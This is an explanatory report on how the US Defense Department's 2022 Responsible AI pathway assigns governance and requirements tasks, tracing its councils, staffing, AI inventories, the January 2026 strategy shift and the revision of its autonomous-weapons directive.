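# Governance and Requirements in the US Defense Department's 2022 Responsible AI Pathway

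## The 2022 pathway and how it assigns work

The US Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) is a plan for putting the department's five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) into practice. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed it in June 2022. The pathway has six parts and assigns 64 numbered tasks to offices across the department. Sixteen of the tasks fall under governance, which covers who oversees AI inside the department and who is accountable for it. Four fall under requirements validation, the step at which officials formally confirm that the military needs a proposed capability and that they have properly stated what it must be able to do.

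The Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, uses the term AI broadly for machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns or making predictions. One well-known example is Maven, a project DoD began in 2017, which picks out objects in imagery and video so that military commands can locate them. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that DoD had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026. GAO published the figure in its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*.

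Responsible AI (RAI) is DoD's term for designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with its ethical principles. According to GAO's summary of the pathway, part of DoD's case for RAI is that trustworthy systems will come into use faster, because people hesitate to use systems they do not trust.

### The five principles

DoD adopted its AI Ethical Principles on 21 February 2020. It was the first military in the world to adopt such principles, according to CDAO's *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), an announcement from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads DoD's work on AI. In a memorandum that Hicks signed on 26 May 2021, the Department of Defense (2021) restated the five principles. In plain terms they are:

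- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and care with AI, and they remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use it.
- Equitable: DoD takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias in its AI to a minimum.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand a system's technology, development and operation well enough for their jobs, and its methods, data sources and design records are open to audit.
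- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers design a system to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or shut it down if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

The principles apply to AI of any scale, in both weapons and business software, but some are harder than others to turn into instructions for an engineer or a buyer. A tester can check whether an operator is able to shut a system down much more easily than whether somebody exercised an "appropriate" level of judgment. The principle on bias requires deliberate steps without setting a limit on how much bias is acceptable. Somebody in DoD therefore has to decide what each principle means for a given system, and somebody else has to check that decision.

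### From the principles to a plan

The CDAO traces the effort back to 2018, when a defense strategy called for lawful and ethical use of AI and Congress told DoD to develop ethical, legal and other policies to govern it. The principles followed in 2020. Hicks's memorandum of May 2021 then began to turn them into work for particular offices. She set out six "foundational tenets", the priority areas under which the later plan groups its tasks:

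1. RAI governance: structures and processes for oversight and accountability, in each part of DoD and across the whole.
2. Warfighter trust: training, and testing that includes real-time monitoring and feedback from users.
3. AI product and acquisition lifecycle: tools, policies and guidance for managing risk as DoD develops and buys AI.
4. Requirements validation: RAI in all applicable AI requirements, including those that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior military body, approves.
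5. Responsible AI ecosystem: cooperation with other agencies, universities, industry and allies.
6. AI workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people who know how to apply RAI.

The memorandum also created the RAI Working Council, the cross-department group that wrote the pathway. Its members were colonels, Navy captains or civilians of equivalent grade. They came from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, the offices of the general counsel and the inspector general, and about a dozen other offices. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then DoD's coordinator for RAI, was to train them and lead the work.

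Hicks gave the council 90 days to produce a first version of the pathway and 150 days, until 23 October 2021, to produce a final one. She also required the pathway to include "executable and practical actions", timelines, metrics "as applicable", and a proposal for the council's future role.

The final version came almost eight months late. Hicks signed it on 15 June 2022, according to markings in the file that the Department of Defense first posted, and the CDAO announced it a week later. In the meantime, DoD had closed the office that Hicks put in charge. Guidance issued in December 2021 placed the new CDAO directly under the Deputy Secretary. The CDAO took over the work of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, none of which remained independent, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full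 Operational Capability*. The reorganization may explain some of the delay, but the CDAO gave no reason for it when announcing the pathway.

Anyone looking for the pathway today may come across what appears to be a newer edition. In October 2024 DoD posted a copy under a file name that begins "2024-06". It is almost certainly the 2022 text posted again:

- The office that linked to the file, in CDAO's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), called it simply the pathway and mentioned no revision.
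- The Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Fact Sheet* (2024), which appeared in August of that year, dates the pathway to June 2022. The next sentence of the fact sheet records an update to a different DoD policy, so its writers would probably have noted a new edition of the pathway two months after it came out.
- GAO's history of RAI guidance, written in 2026, goes from the 2022 pathway to a 2023 data and AI strategy and then to a new AI strategy in January 2026.

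The dated publication list in CDAO's *Resources* doesn't include a June 2024 edition either, but it also omits the 2022 original, so the absence proves little.

### How to read a line of effort

DoD calls each numbered task in the pathway a line of effort. Governance has 16 of them and requirements validation has 4, which leaves 44 for the other four tenets. Each line names an office of primary responsibility, which leads and coordinates the work. A few also state a time.

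Line 1.2.1 shows how the pathway assigns work. The first digit marks the tenet (governance), the second a group of related tasks within it, and the third the task itself. Under this line, the RAI Leads, the officials named in each part of DoD to carry out the pathway there, must report to the CDAO at least once a year on "exemplary" uses of AI, best practices, the ways AI systems fail, and strategies for reducing risk. When the plan came out, FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) singled out this duty and described it as due within a year. An outsider can infer that, if the task is being completed, the CDAO should have had a first set of reports by June 2023 and a new set every year since.

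Only one other line of the 20 under the two tenets states a time, so most are harder to check. Line 1.2.3 calls for another report from the RAI Leads, first within six months of the plan's approval (by mid-December 2022) and then yearly. The other 18 lines, including all four on requirements, have no date. Under the pathway, the responsible offices set the deadlines for these 18 lines themselves.

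Hicks had asked for a plan with timelines, but for nine-tenths of these tasks she received only a commitment to write the timelines later. There is a reasonable case for this. The office that has to rewrite a manual or set up a reporting system knows how long the job will take better than a drafting group does, and a date chosen without that knowledge is easy to miss and then ignore. But an office that sets its own deadline can also move it, and unless the office publishes the date, nobody outside DoD can tell whether the work is late. For most of the 20 lines, the practical test of completion is therefore whether the product exists, such as a body that meets or revised guidance that is in force.

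The verbs matter for the same reason. Some lines require an office to do or establish something, while others require it only to "explore" an option or "recommend" a change. An office that must establish a process is finished when the process is running. One that must explore a process is finished once it has looked into it, even if it then decides to do nothing, and one that must recommend a change is finished once it has made the recommendation, even if officials reject it. Two lines can therefore both count as complete when only one has changed how DoD handles AI.

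### What authority the plan has

The pathway is a strategy, not a statute or one of the numbered directives that set DoD's standing policies. Its authority comes from Hicks's signature as Deputy Secretary. The Deputy Secretary's instructions apply to every component, DoD's term for any organization within it, such as a military department, combatant command or defense agency. A later deputy secretary can replace the pathway. The CDAO's own powers rest on a numbered directive, which gives the office primary policy oversight of how DoD develops and deploys AI.

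The plan also had no dedicated funding. According to GAO, it has components identify the resources, staff and expertise for their lines of effort. This probably weakens the plan more than its legal form does. A component with other priorities can avoid a task without refusing it by assigning it few people and a distant deadline.

Drawing on GAO's findings, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that DoD is building weapons and other AI projects that, according to officials, do not always adhere closely to its own guidelines. This shows that a project can go ahead without following the guidance closely. However, the finding concerns DoD's AI guidelines in general, so it does not settle how any one of the 20 lines has fared.

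### Central coordination, decentralized execution

Under the pathway, the CDAO leads all aspects of DoD's AI adoption, including RAI and the ethical principles, and issues guidance and policies for the whole department. The components carry out the work. CDAO officials described this arrangement to GAO as "federated" and collaborative.

The CDAO explained in 2022 that DoD took this approach to advance RAI across a very large organization without slowing its forces down. That reasoning is easy to follow, since the principles apply to targeting aids and payroll tools alike. A single office could hardly supervise every such project, or know each one as well as the people running it.

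The drawback is that the CDAO, the coordinating office, does not run most of the projects and learns how they are going largely from what the components report. This may partly explain why the only two lines with a stated time are both reports from the components' RAI Leads. If those reports are late or lack detail, the CDAO has little basis for judging whether the rest of the plan is on track.

The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until a memorandum of 14 August 2025 moved it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. DoD presented the move as a way to drive the adoption of AI. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* cites some analysts who argued that it could signal less attention to AI and create new bureaucratic barriers. The office that coordinates the pathway is now separated by an extra layer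 of management from the Deputy Secretary, whose authority backs the plan.

The pathway remains in use. CDAO's undated web page, *Responsible AI*, offers it to DoD staff as a resource, and GAO still relied on it in October 2026 to explain who does what. But the meaning of "Responsible AI" has changed. In the January 2026 AI strategy, the Secretary of Defense directed that, under Responsible AI, the department should use models free from "usage policy" constraints that may limit lawful military applications. Such constraints are typically a developer's rules on what customers may do with its model. The Secretary also made the "objectivity" of models a primary criterion in buying them. Neither point appears among the five principles of 2020, and offices with unfinished tasks under the 2022 plan now have to reconcile those principles with the new strategy.

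## Oversight bodies, responsible officials and measures of progress

The first seven governance tasks, lines 1.1.1 to 1.1.7, put in place the people and bodies that the rest of the plan relies on. Under the pathway, reports on RAI travel upward through four levels:

1. RAI Leads report on progress in their own organizations and on barriers that they need someone to remove.
2. The RAI Working Council, which brings the leads together, receives those reports and helps the CDAO track progress across DoD.
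3. The CDAO Council, a body at the level of four-star officers, oversees data, analytics and AI for the whole department.
4. The Deputy Secretary hears of a problem through the CDAO Council "when necessary".

In describing this chain, the Department of Defense named nobody to decide when a problem needs to go to the top.

### The two councils

To change from a drafting group to a permanent body, the Working Council had to replace its original members with the new RAI Leads and adopt a charter approved by the CDAO. A signed charter and a series of meeting records would show that the change was complete.

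GAO found that the council still had no charter in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a web article that quotes GAO's report at length. CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The meetings stopped after GAO had begun its audit in September 2024.

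Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into RAI problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work under the pathway, and Air Force officials building their own governance structure struggled to learn what other components were doing. GAO warned that without a charter the council could lapse again. Under the pathway the charter needs only the CDAO's approval, so disagreement elsewhere in DoD does not easily explain four years without one.

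Above the Working Council, DoD replaced the three-star AI Executive Steering Group with the four-star CDAO Council. Officials at the four-star level can usually commit their organizations' money and people, though they have less time for any one subject. The Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), the directive that serves as the CDAO's charter, requires the CDAO to establish and chair the council. The directive does not list the council's members, set a meeting schedule or mention the Working Council, which has no such written basis.

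### RAI Leads

Line 1.1.2, naming the RAI Leads, has to come before most of the other work. The pathway assigns six other governance lines to the leads, so a component without a lead has nobody to do those tasks or represent it on the Working Council.

The pathway is inconsistent about who appoints the responsible AI leads. In the table of tasks, members of the Working Council appoint them, but in the glossary this falls to members of the CDAO Council, who sit several ranks higher. A lead chosen by a four-star officer will probably find it easier to get a program manager's attention. The difference also affects who has to answer for a vacancy.

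CDAO officials told GAO that appointing responsible AI leads was one of the first lines of effort to be completed. That is plausible, since the pathway lets an organization hire a lead or designate one by adding a title to an existing job. A list of leads by component would confirm the officials' account. To judge whether the leads can do the work, an outsider would also need to know how much time they have for the role.

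### Staff for the CDAO's RAI office

Line 1.1.1 concerns the CDAO's RAI staff. Diane Staheli joined the CDAO from MIT in 2022 as chief of RAI and saw the pathway through to publication while planning to expand her team, according to CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*. In 2023 a resourcing memo authorized ten RAI positions, including one for an AI ethicist.

This line is the easiest of the seven to judge, because anyone can compare filled posts with authorized ones. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told Eisner that this was "a very small number of folks" for such a large responsibility. The three don't have to examine every DoD AI project, because the components do most of the work under the plan. But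 they belong to the division that, according to CDAO officials, is meant to build trust in AI across DoD through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy barriers.

The vacancies are part of a wider loss of staff. The news site DefenseScoop reported that senior leaders and technical employees left the CDAO in large numbers in 2025, during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, and that budget documents showed the office of its chief technology officer "no longer exists or manages resources". Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, later told DefenseScoop that he was on a "recruiting binge" to rebuild the CDAO. This seems to have done little for the RAI posts, which GAO reported the CDAO was unlikely to fill while it restructured.

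### Measures of adoption

Two of the lines of effort call for measures of how far DoD has adopted RAI, one for the department as a whole and the other for each component. Each would be complete once the measures had been defined and had produced at least one round of results. A useful measure would describe the AI systems themselves, for example the share of projects with a documented risk review or a named person who can shut the system down.

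According to GAO, CDAO documents showed that 29 of the pathway's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026. This count tracks whether tasks are finished, but finishing a task does not necessarily mean that the department has adopted the practice.

DoD also did some work on measures for its 2023 data and AI adoption strategy, which covers much more than RAI. A working group with people from 44 DoD organizations met in March and May 2024 and produced a work plan for the strategy's metrics. CDAO officials expected the group to report to the CDAO Council at the end of fiscal year 2024 and annually afterwards.

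In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered new measures of progress in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). The CDAO must track how quickly its priority projects deploy AI, how long their operational cycles take, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission effect. A team that spends a month testing a model for bias will look slower on the first two measures, and it may get no credit for usage or mission effect unless the testing improves results in the field.

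GAO surveyed ten DoD components about one AI project each, which gives some idea of oversight below the department level. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. But three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. A component that does not know this would struggle to measure adoption past the design stage. GAO cautions that the results cannot be generalized to DoD as a whole.

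### Expert staff for the offices that check

The Pathway also seeks AI expertise for three kinds of oversight office: the Inspector General, the testing office, and the office for privacy and civil liberties. Auditors who cannot tell a sound test of a model from a poor one have to rely on the explanations of the people they audit. Filled posts that require AI skills would show that this goal had been met, as would audits that examine particular systems in technical detail.

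The evidence here is thin. The Inspector General evaluated the CDAO in 2024 but looked only at strategy and policy, deferring a planned examination of how the CDAO buys and develops AI products to a possible later review. David Edwards, a division director in the Inspector General's office, told Federal News Network in December 2024 that his office would work on several AI projects in 2025, including Maven. That suggests the office has some capacity to examine individual systems, but doesn't show how many specialists it has.

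### Raising a concern

The pathway also calls for channels for reporting concerns about AI. A published procedure would be the minimum evidence of completion, and a record of concerns and how they were handled would be better. DoD staff can already use the Inspector General's hotline, and the department protects employees who disclose possible fraud, waste or abuse, but a model that accidentally treats one group worse than another may not seem to fit any of those categories.

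Suppose a developer in a Navy office builds a model that ranks sailors for places on a training course. In July she finds that it ranks women below men with the same test scores. She tells the component's RAI Lead, who can ask the team to fix the model that week. If the managers think the gap is tolerable and keep using the model, the lead has to escalate the matter, but the text requires only that it appear in a report made at least once a year. If the last report was submitted in June, the next could be eleven months away.

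From there the Working Council could discuss the case and pass it to the CDAO Council, which could take it to the Deputy Secretary. The pathway sets no deadline for a response at any of these levels. The lead could call the CDAO the same afternoon, and a good lead probably would, but the speed of the response would then depend on the people involved rather than the procedure. If the developer had raised her concern in January 2025, the Working Council would not have met for at least seven months.

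### The governance framework and the Inspector General's evaluation

The remaining line calls for an updated governance framework that specifies which bodies oversee AI and what each may decide. The best public evidence on this line comes from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The evaluators reviewed directives, drafts and correspondence, and interviewed officials from the CDAO, the Chief Information Officer's staff, the privacy and civil liberties office, and the administrative office responsible for issuing the charter. According to the report, the evaluation ran from January 2023 to June 2024, but the project number and Federal News Network's account both suggest that it began in January 2024.

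The main finding was that DoD had not clearly defined the CDAO's role. In the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, Hicks had asked for a charter to be ready for her approval by 1 June 2022. The charter and the more detailed instruction meant to accompany it were still drafts in June 2024. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across DoD and a shortage of staff to publish policies.

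The delay caused confusion. The CDAO was responsible for "enabling digital infrastructure", while the Chief Information Officer was responsible for information systems, and the two offices disagreed about what "infrastructure" covered. The evaluators also found more than 60 policy documents that still named one of the CDAO's four predecessor offices as their owner, so an engineer checking who set the rules for AI could easily have found a document from an office that no longer existed. The drafts of the new charter and instruction would have absorbed or canceled only six of these documents.

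The Inspector General recommended that the CDAO publish a plan for carrying out the 2023 adoption strategy and finish the charter and the instruction. The CDAO's acting deputy for policy neither agreed nor disagreed. He denied that the lack of a formal plan had impeded the office, which he said was already following written guidance. His reply dates that guidance to March 2023, eight months before the strategy it implements. GAO's date of March 2024 is almost certainly right. The deputy conceded that DoD might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but he attributed this to the department's "siloed structure". The evaluators did not adopt that explanation because they had no evidence for it.

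He also supplied the finished guidance, and the Inspector General closed the first recommendation. The charter took effect on 18 November 2024, almost two and a half years after Hicks's date and the same day the DoD Office of Inspector General announced its report. Edwards credited the evaluation with helping to speed up the charter. The accompanying instruction was still a draft that December.

The charter made the CDAO's duties on RAI much firmer. The CDAO must lead policy on AI assurance, including the application of the five 2020 principles and responsible AI practices. It may also obtain the reports and information it needs for its work, which gives it a clear basis for pressing a component that sends nothing. Under the charter, the CDAO reported directly to the Secretary of Defense, whereas GAO says it had previously reported through the Deputy Secretary. Neither reporting line has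 applied since August 2025.

### The January 2026 strategy and the bodies that remain

When the CDAO moved under Michael's office in August 2025, a defense official told MeriTalk that it would keep all its statutory duties and that the change would add no layers of review. Andrew Mapes of the CDAO argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new position sent "strong signals to the department" that AI was a priority.

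Freedberg's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* reported that some former officials feared others would see the CDAO's move to a research office as a demotion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argued that the move reinforces the idea that AI is still a research project, when the pressing task is to get it into use.

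Hegseth then set a new direction in his strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, whose passage on Responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ruled out usage-policy constraints on lawful military applications and barred models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. He gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. The CDAO must also bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

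Hegseth's memorandum does not mention the 2020 principles. They appear to remain DoD policy, since the 2024 charter directs the CDAO to apply them and GAO still defined Responsible AI by them in October 2026. Some of the new instructions are compatible with the principles, because a model free of a vendor's usage rules can still have an off switch, careful testing and a responsible operator. But contract language on lawful use does not advance the principle of traceability. An Air Force respondent to GAO's survey complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

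The memorandum's treatment of procedure is a greater difficulty. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where DoD must eliminate "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The pathway is not a statute, so it seems the board could waive its tasks, though this does not mean it has waived any.

In the memorandum, Hegseth also gave each service chief and combatant commander 30 days to name an AI Integration Lead, who works with the CDAO on fitting AI into the way forces fight. He did not connect these officials to the RAI Leads or mention either council. The new projects report monthly to the Deputy Secretary and to Michael, while the RAI Leads report yearly, so a component short of staff is likely to attend to the monthly report first.

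Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which the dangers of moving slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech that January he called it unacceptable for DoD to work on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". The Council on Foreign Relations article calls the choice between speed and responsible use a false one. GAO's survey gives that view some support, because some respondents described a need for more RAI help. Officials told GAO that better access to RAI expertise would help them incorporate AI responsibly, and a Marine Corps response noted that RAI tools were unavailable on classified systems.

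The government still uses the language of responsibility. The CDAO's website currently describes technology as useless without trust and people as the ultimate decision-makers. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), requires systems in the field to be controllable and to preserve clear lines of accountability. Those aims are close to DoD's "responsible" and "governable" principles.

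GAO recommended in October 2026 that the CDAO give the Working Council a charter and address the shortage of RAI staff. A GAO representative told Eisner that DoD had agreed to both recommendations by email but had carried out neither by 22 October. If the CDAO writes the charter, it will have to decide whether the council works from the 2020 principles, the 2026 memorandum, or some reconciliation of the two.

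## Reports, inventories, planning and weapons review

The other nine governance lines mostly call for documents: reports, a catalog of AI projects, passages in strategies and budget guidance, and changes to the rules for weapons. Officials could write most of these without changing how any AI system works.

### Sharing what worked and what failed

Under line 1.2.1, the RAI Leads report yearly to the CDAO on good uses of AI, failures and remedies. These reports are meant to feed a central repository under line 1.2.2, which is separate from the requirements tenet's repository of reusable requirements. Suppose an Army team trains a vehicle detector on desert imagery and finds that it misses trucks parked in snow. A Marine Corps team buying a similar detector could look up that finding in the repository and add snow to its tests before paying, rather than risk discovering the fault in the field.

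The weak point is that the pathway offers no obvious reward for candor, and a component that reports its failures fully will look worse than one that doesn't. A repository of success stories would be easy to fill but of little use to the Marines.

None of the yearly reports appears to be public. The closest outside evidence concerns purchasing, which is only part of what line 1.2.1 covers. In a 2026 review of 13 AI acquisitions at DoD and three other agencies, GAO found that the agencies did not regularly collect and share what they had learned from buying AI. GAO recommended that each agency change its policies to require officials to do so, and DoD agreed. The recommendation came almost four years after the pathway and is very close to what the RAI Leads should already have been doing.

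In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would go further by creating a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Including near misses is sensible because people can report them before anyone is hurt, when they have less reason to keep quiet.

Line 1.2.3 calls for a report on barriers to RAI, first due by 15 December 2022. Four days later, the CDAO published its interview with Staheli, the RAI chief, who described work on tools, training and the AI inventory and promised to report on the pathway's progress the following year. She did not mention a report on barriers, but an interview wouldn't necessarily cover an internal report, so the omission doesn't show that the leads missed the deadline. A thorough report could have raised the problems of scarce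 expertise and tools that were unavailable on classified systems years before components complained to GAO about them.

### Counting the department's AI

Line 1.2.4 calls for an inventory of DoD's AI activities, with their budget lines and partners. Much of the oversight described so far depends on this inventory, because RAI Leads cannot report failures in systems they don't know about, and the CDAO needs the total number of projects to calculate what share has had a risk review.

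Congress had already told the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in December 2020 to list every AI activity with its budget line, current and planned funding, academic or industry partners, and whoever was due to take over the finished product. The center delivered a first inventory in April 2021, and GAO examined it in two reports published in early 2022.

The inventory had 685 entries. GAO attributes 232 to the Army, 215 to the Navy, 80 to the Air Force and Space Force together, 33 to the Marine Corps, and 125 to the rest of DoD. Research and development accounts funded 602 of them and procurement accounts funded 83, which suggests that most of the AI in the inventory was still some way from routine use. The center had improved on earlier efforts, as only 135 of the 685 activities had appeared in DoD's information technology budget for fiscal year 2021.

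But the total is hard to interpret, partly because DoD had not settled what counted as AI. GAO surveyed 39 DoD organizations and found no consistent definition of AI and no consistent way to identify or track it. The center sorted entries into "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling", but GAO left the definitions out of its public report because DoD considered them sensitive. An outsider therefore can't tell whether, for example, a project to clean up data for later model training would count.

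AI is also usually part of a larger system. A missile program's budget documents, for example, need not separately list any software that recognizes targets. DoD's rules for reporting technology spending exempted investments embedded in weapon systems, on the grounds that they were not readily identifiable in the budget. This made some of the AI that most needs oversight especially hard to find.

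The inventory's count of 685 might be higher or lower than the true number of AI systems, because its entries were projects and budget accounts, and the center could not identify which of them were related. A system with one account for research and another for purchase could appear as two entries, while five models under a single account could appear as one.

The inventory certainly missed some projects. The center left out classified work and projects paid for from operations and maintenance funds because it could not process those budget documents by machine, and it could not estimate how many projects it had missed. It also could not total DoD's spending on AI or separate warfighting projects from logistics projects, because the documents often lacked a description of the AI or a figure for its share of a project's cost.

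The center planned to fill these gaps with a new database that would have its core functions by December 2021 and meet Congress's remaining requirements by August 2022. GAO found that the plan gave no durations for the tasks and stopped at the end of 2021. After the pathway came out, the work continued under the CDAO. Staheli said in her December 2022 interview that her colleagues were using GameChanger, a search tool on DoD's Advana data platform, to collect data for line 1.2.4.

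GAO made seven recommendations on DoD's AI strategies, inventory and collaboration, and DoD agreed to all seven. GAO now lists six as implemented. One of the six was for an inventory roadmap. After an October 2023 executive order, the White House budget office asked DoD for a plan to capture AI investments, and DoD then supplied the roadmap. Another was for common terminology, which the CDAO addressed in a September 2023 memo.

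These closures are limited evidence of progress. GAO closed the recommendations for a plan and a vocabulary after seeing both, without determining that the inventory itself was complete. It also closed a recommendation about bringing users onto a shared AI development platform after DoD abandoned the platform for alternatives. In the one recommendation still open, GAO asks DoD to define its organizations' roles when they work together on AI. The CDAO planned to publish a directive on those roles after its charter, but had not done so by August 2025, when DoD ordered a revision of the charter.

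### The separate list of AI uses

In late 2024 the CDAO announced that it was building an internal list of AI "use cases". This list had a different source and purpose from the inventory under line 1.2.4. Memorandum M-24-10, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, required agencies to manage the risks of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Although a law exempts DoD from the public inventory that other agencies must file, the CDAO committed to keeping its internal list to similar standards and identifying the uses that needed extra safeguards.

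For a predictive model for aircraft repairs, for example, the 2021 inventory would record the accounts that paid for it, perhaps more than once, while the list of use cases would record what the Air Force does with it. If another service adopted the same model to screen job applicants, that would be a new use with quite different risks, but it might not need a new budget line.

The difference between the 685 entries of 2021 and the 378 uses that DoD had counted by February 2026 is therefore not evidence that its AI shrank by almost half. A complete account would require both lists and a way to match each use to the program that pays for it.

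The rules behind the newer list are changing too. The CDAO was also preparing to apply National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era order on AI, but President Trump rescinded it in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). NSPM-11 called for a new policy within 90 days on governing AI in national security systems. That policy must include reporting requirements, so DoD may again have to change what it records.

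### Strategies and budget plans

Lines 1.3.1 to 1.3.3 would put RAI into DoD's AI strategies, the Defense Planning Guidance and the military departments' plans. They address the pathway's lack of funding. A service that has written RAI into its plans can better justify paying testers and RAI staff than one that treats RAI as an outside request.

The evidence of progress is strongest for the strategies. In November 2023 the CDAO issued the Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy, which replaced the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy. GAO found that it covered the four parts of GAO's AI accountability framework: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Guidance that the CDAO shared in March 2024 added a yearly check on whether the strategy needed updating and a process for measuring performance. GAO's framework overlaps with the pathway enough to support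 the view that DoD had made real progress on line 1.3.1, though GAO did not assess the strategy against the pathway itself. DoD may need to redo some of that work because the January 2026 AI strategy changed what the department means by RAI.

The Defense Planning Guidance is harder to judge because DoD classifies it, so outsiders have no direct way to see whether anyone added a sentence about RAI. The Secretary of Defense uses the guidance to tell the components what to prioritize when they prepare their budgets, so such a sentence could do more for RAI than several pages in a public strategy.

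GAO's 2022 review provides a baseline for the military departments. GAO assessed nine plans related to the 2018 strategy, five of them from the services. Six plans fully covered a commitment to ethical values, but none fully covered the resources needed or the risks of AI, and five did not address risk at all. An Army official said the Army's 2020 AI strategy may have lacked performance measures because Army strategies do not usually contain them. A Navy official told GAO that the Navy had too few AI systems in use to have data on risk, and that some actions in its 2019 plan were proposals nobody had carried out.

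All of these plans predate the pathway, so they cannot show whether line 1.3.3 succeeded. They do show that the services already endorsed ethical conduct, so another paragraph endorsing it would change little. A plan that named risks and committed staff and money to RAI would be a real advance on the services' position in 2022.

### Whether weapons need an ethics review

DoD's lawyers review new weapons to check that they comply with the law of war. Line 1.4.1 required officials only to consider whether AI also needed a new ethics review.

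The main argument for a separate review is that a weapon can be lawful and still fall short of DoD's principles. Lawyers might conclude that commanders can use an AI-guided munition without breaking the law of war, even if its operators cannot examine why it selected a particular target, which would be a problem under the "traceable" principle. Weapons lawyers also have no reason to review most other military AI, such as a model that ranks sailors for training, even though the principles apply to it.

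However, another review takes time and can produce a second verdict on the same evidence, leaving a program manager unsure which verdict to follow. DoD had already had similar trouble with its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which added a review by senior officials to the ordinary ones. Lawfare reported that the added review's scope and purpose were so unclear that some leaders treated it as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems.

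The later history of that review suggests that confusion over its scope did more harm than the extra step itself. In 2023 DoD kept the review and gave officials a flowchart for working through it. Breaking Defense (2023) said this replaced an amorphous procedure with a clear one. DoD could do the same for ethics by adding specific questions to the legal review of weapons and reserving a separate review for high-risk AI that the lawyers would otherwise never see. No recommendation under line 1.4.1 appears to have been made public, so it is unclear which option officials preferred, if any.

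### The directive on autonomous weapons

Line 1.4.2 aimed more specifically to add the ethical principles to DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The original directive dated from 2012, eight years before DoD adopted the principles. Hicks approved the replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023, seven months after she signed the pathway. The new directive applies to remotely operated armed platforms as well as weapons with more autonomy.

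The revision added an instruction that the use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons "will be consistent with the DoD AI Ethical Principles", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In its summary of the changes, the Department of Defense applied this to design, development and deployment as well as use, and named the pathway alongside the principles. According to Breaking Defense, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with paragraphs setting out the principles, the flowchart, and a new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to oversee the process.

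On a plain reading, DoD completed line 1.4.2. The pathway may not be the only reason, since the old directive's ten-year term ended in 2022 and DoD had to decide what to do with it anyway.

How much the new sentence constrains a weapons program depends on the senior review. According to DoD ManTech, a department website, autonomous weapons need this review before development and deployment unless they meet specific exemptions. The reviewers can then ask for evidence that a weapon is consistent with the principles. An exempt weapon with AI must also be consistent with them, but no senior panel has to check that it is.

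Outsiders cannot see how the checks work in practice. Nine months after the revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Some secrecy about new weapons is reasonable, but DoD could presumably publish how many systems it has reviewed and how many it has sent back without naming them.

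DoD and its critics broadly agree that the revision changed little. A defense official called it "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that DoD was serious about having policies for these weapons, but judged the directive an inadequate response to the weapons' ethical, legal and security risks.

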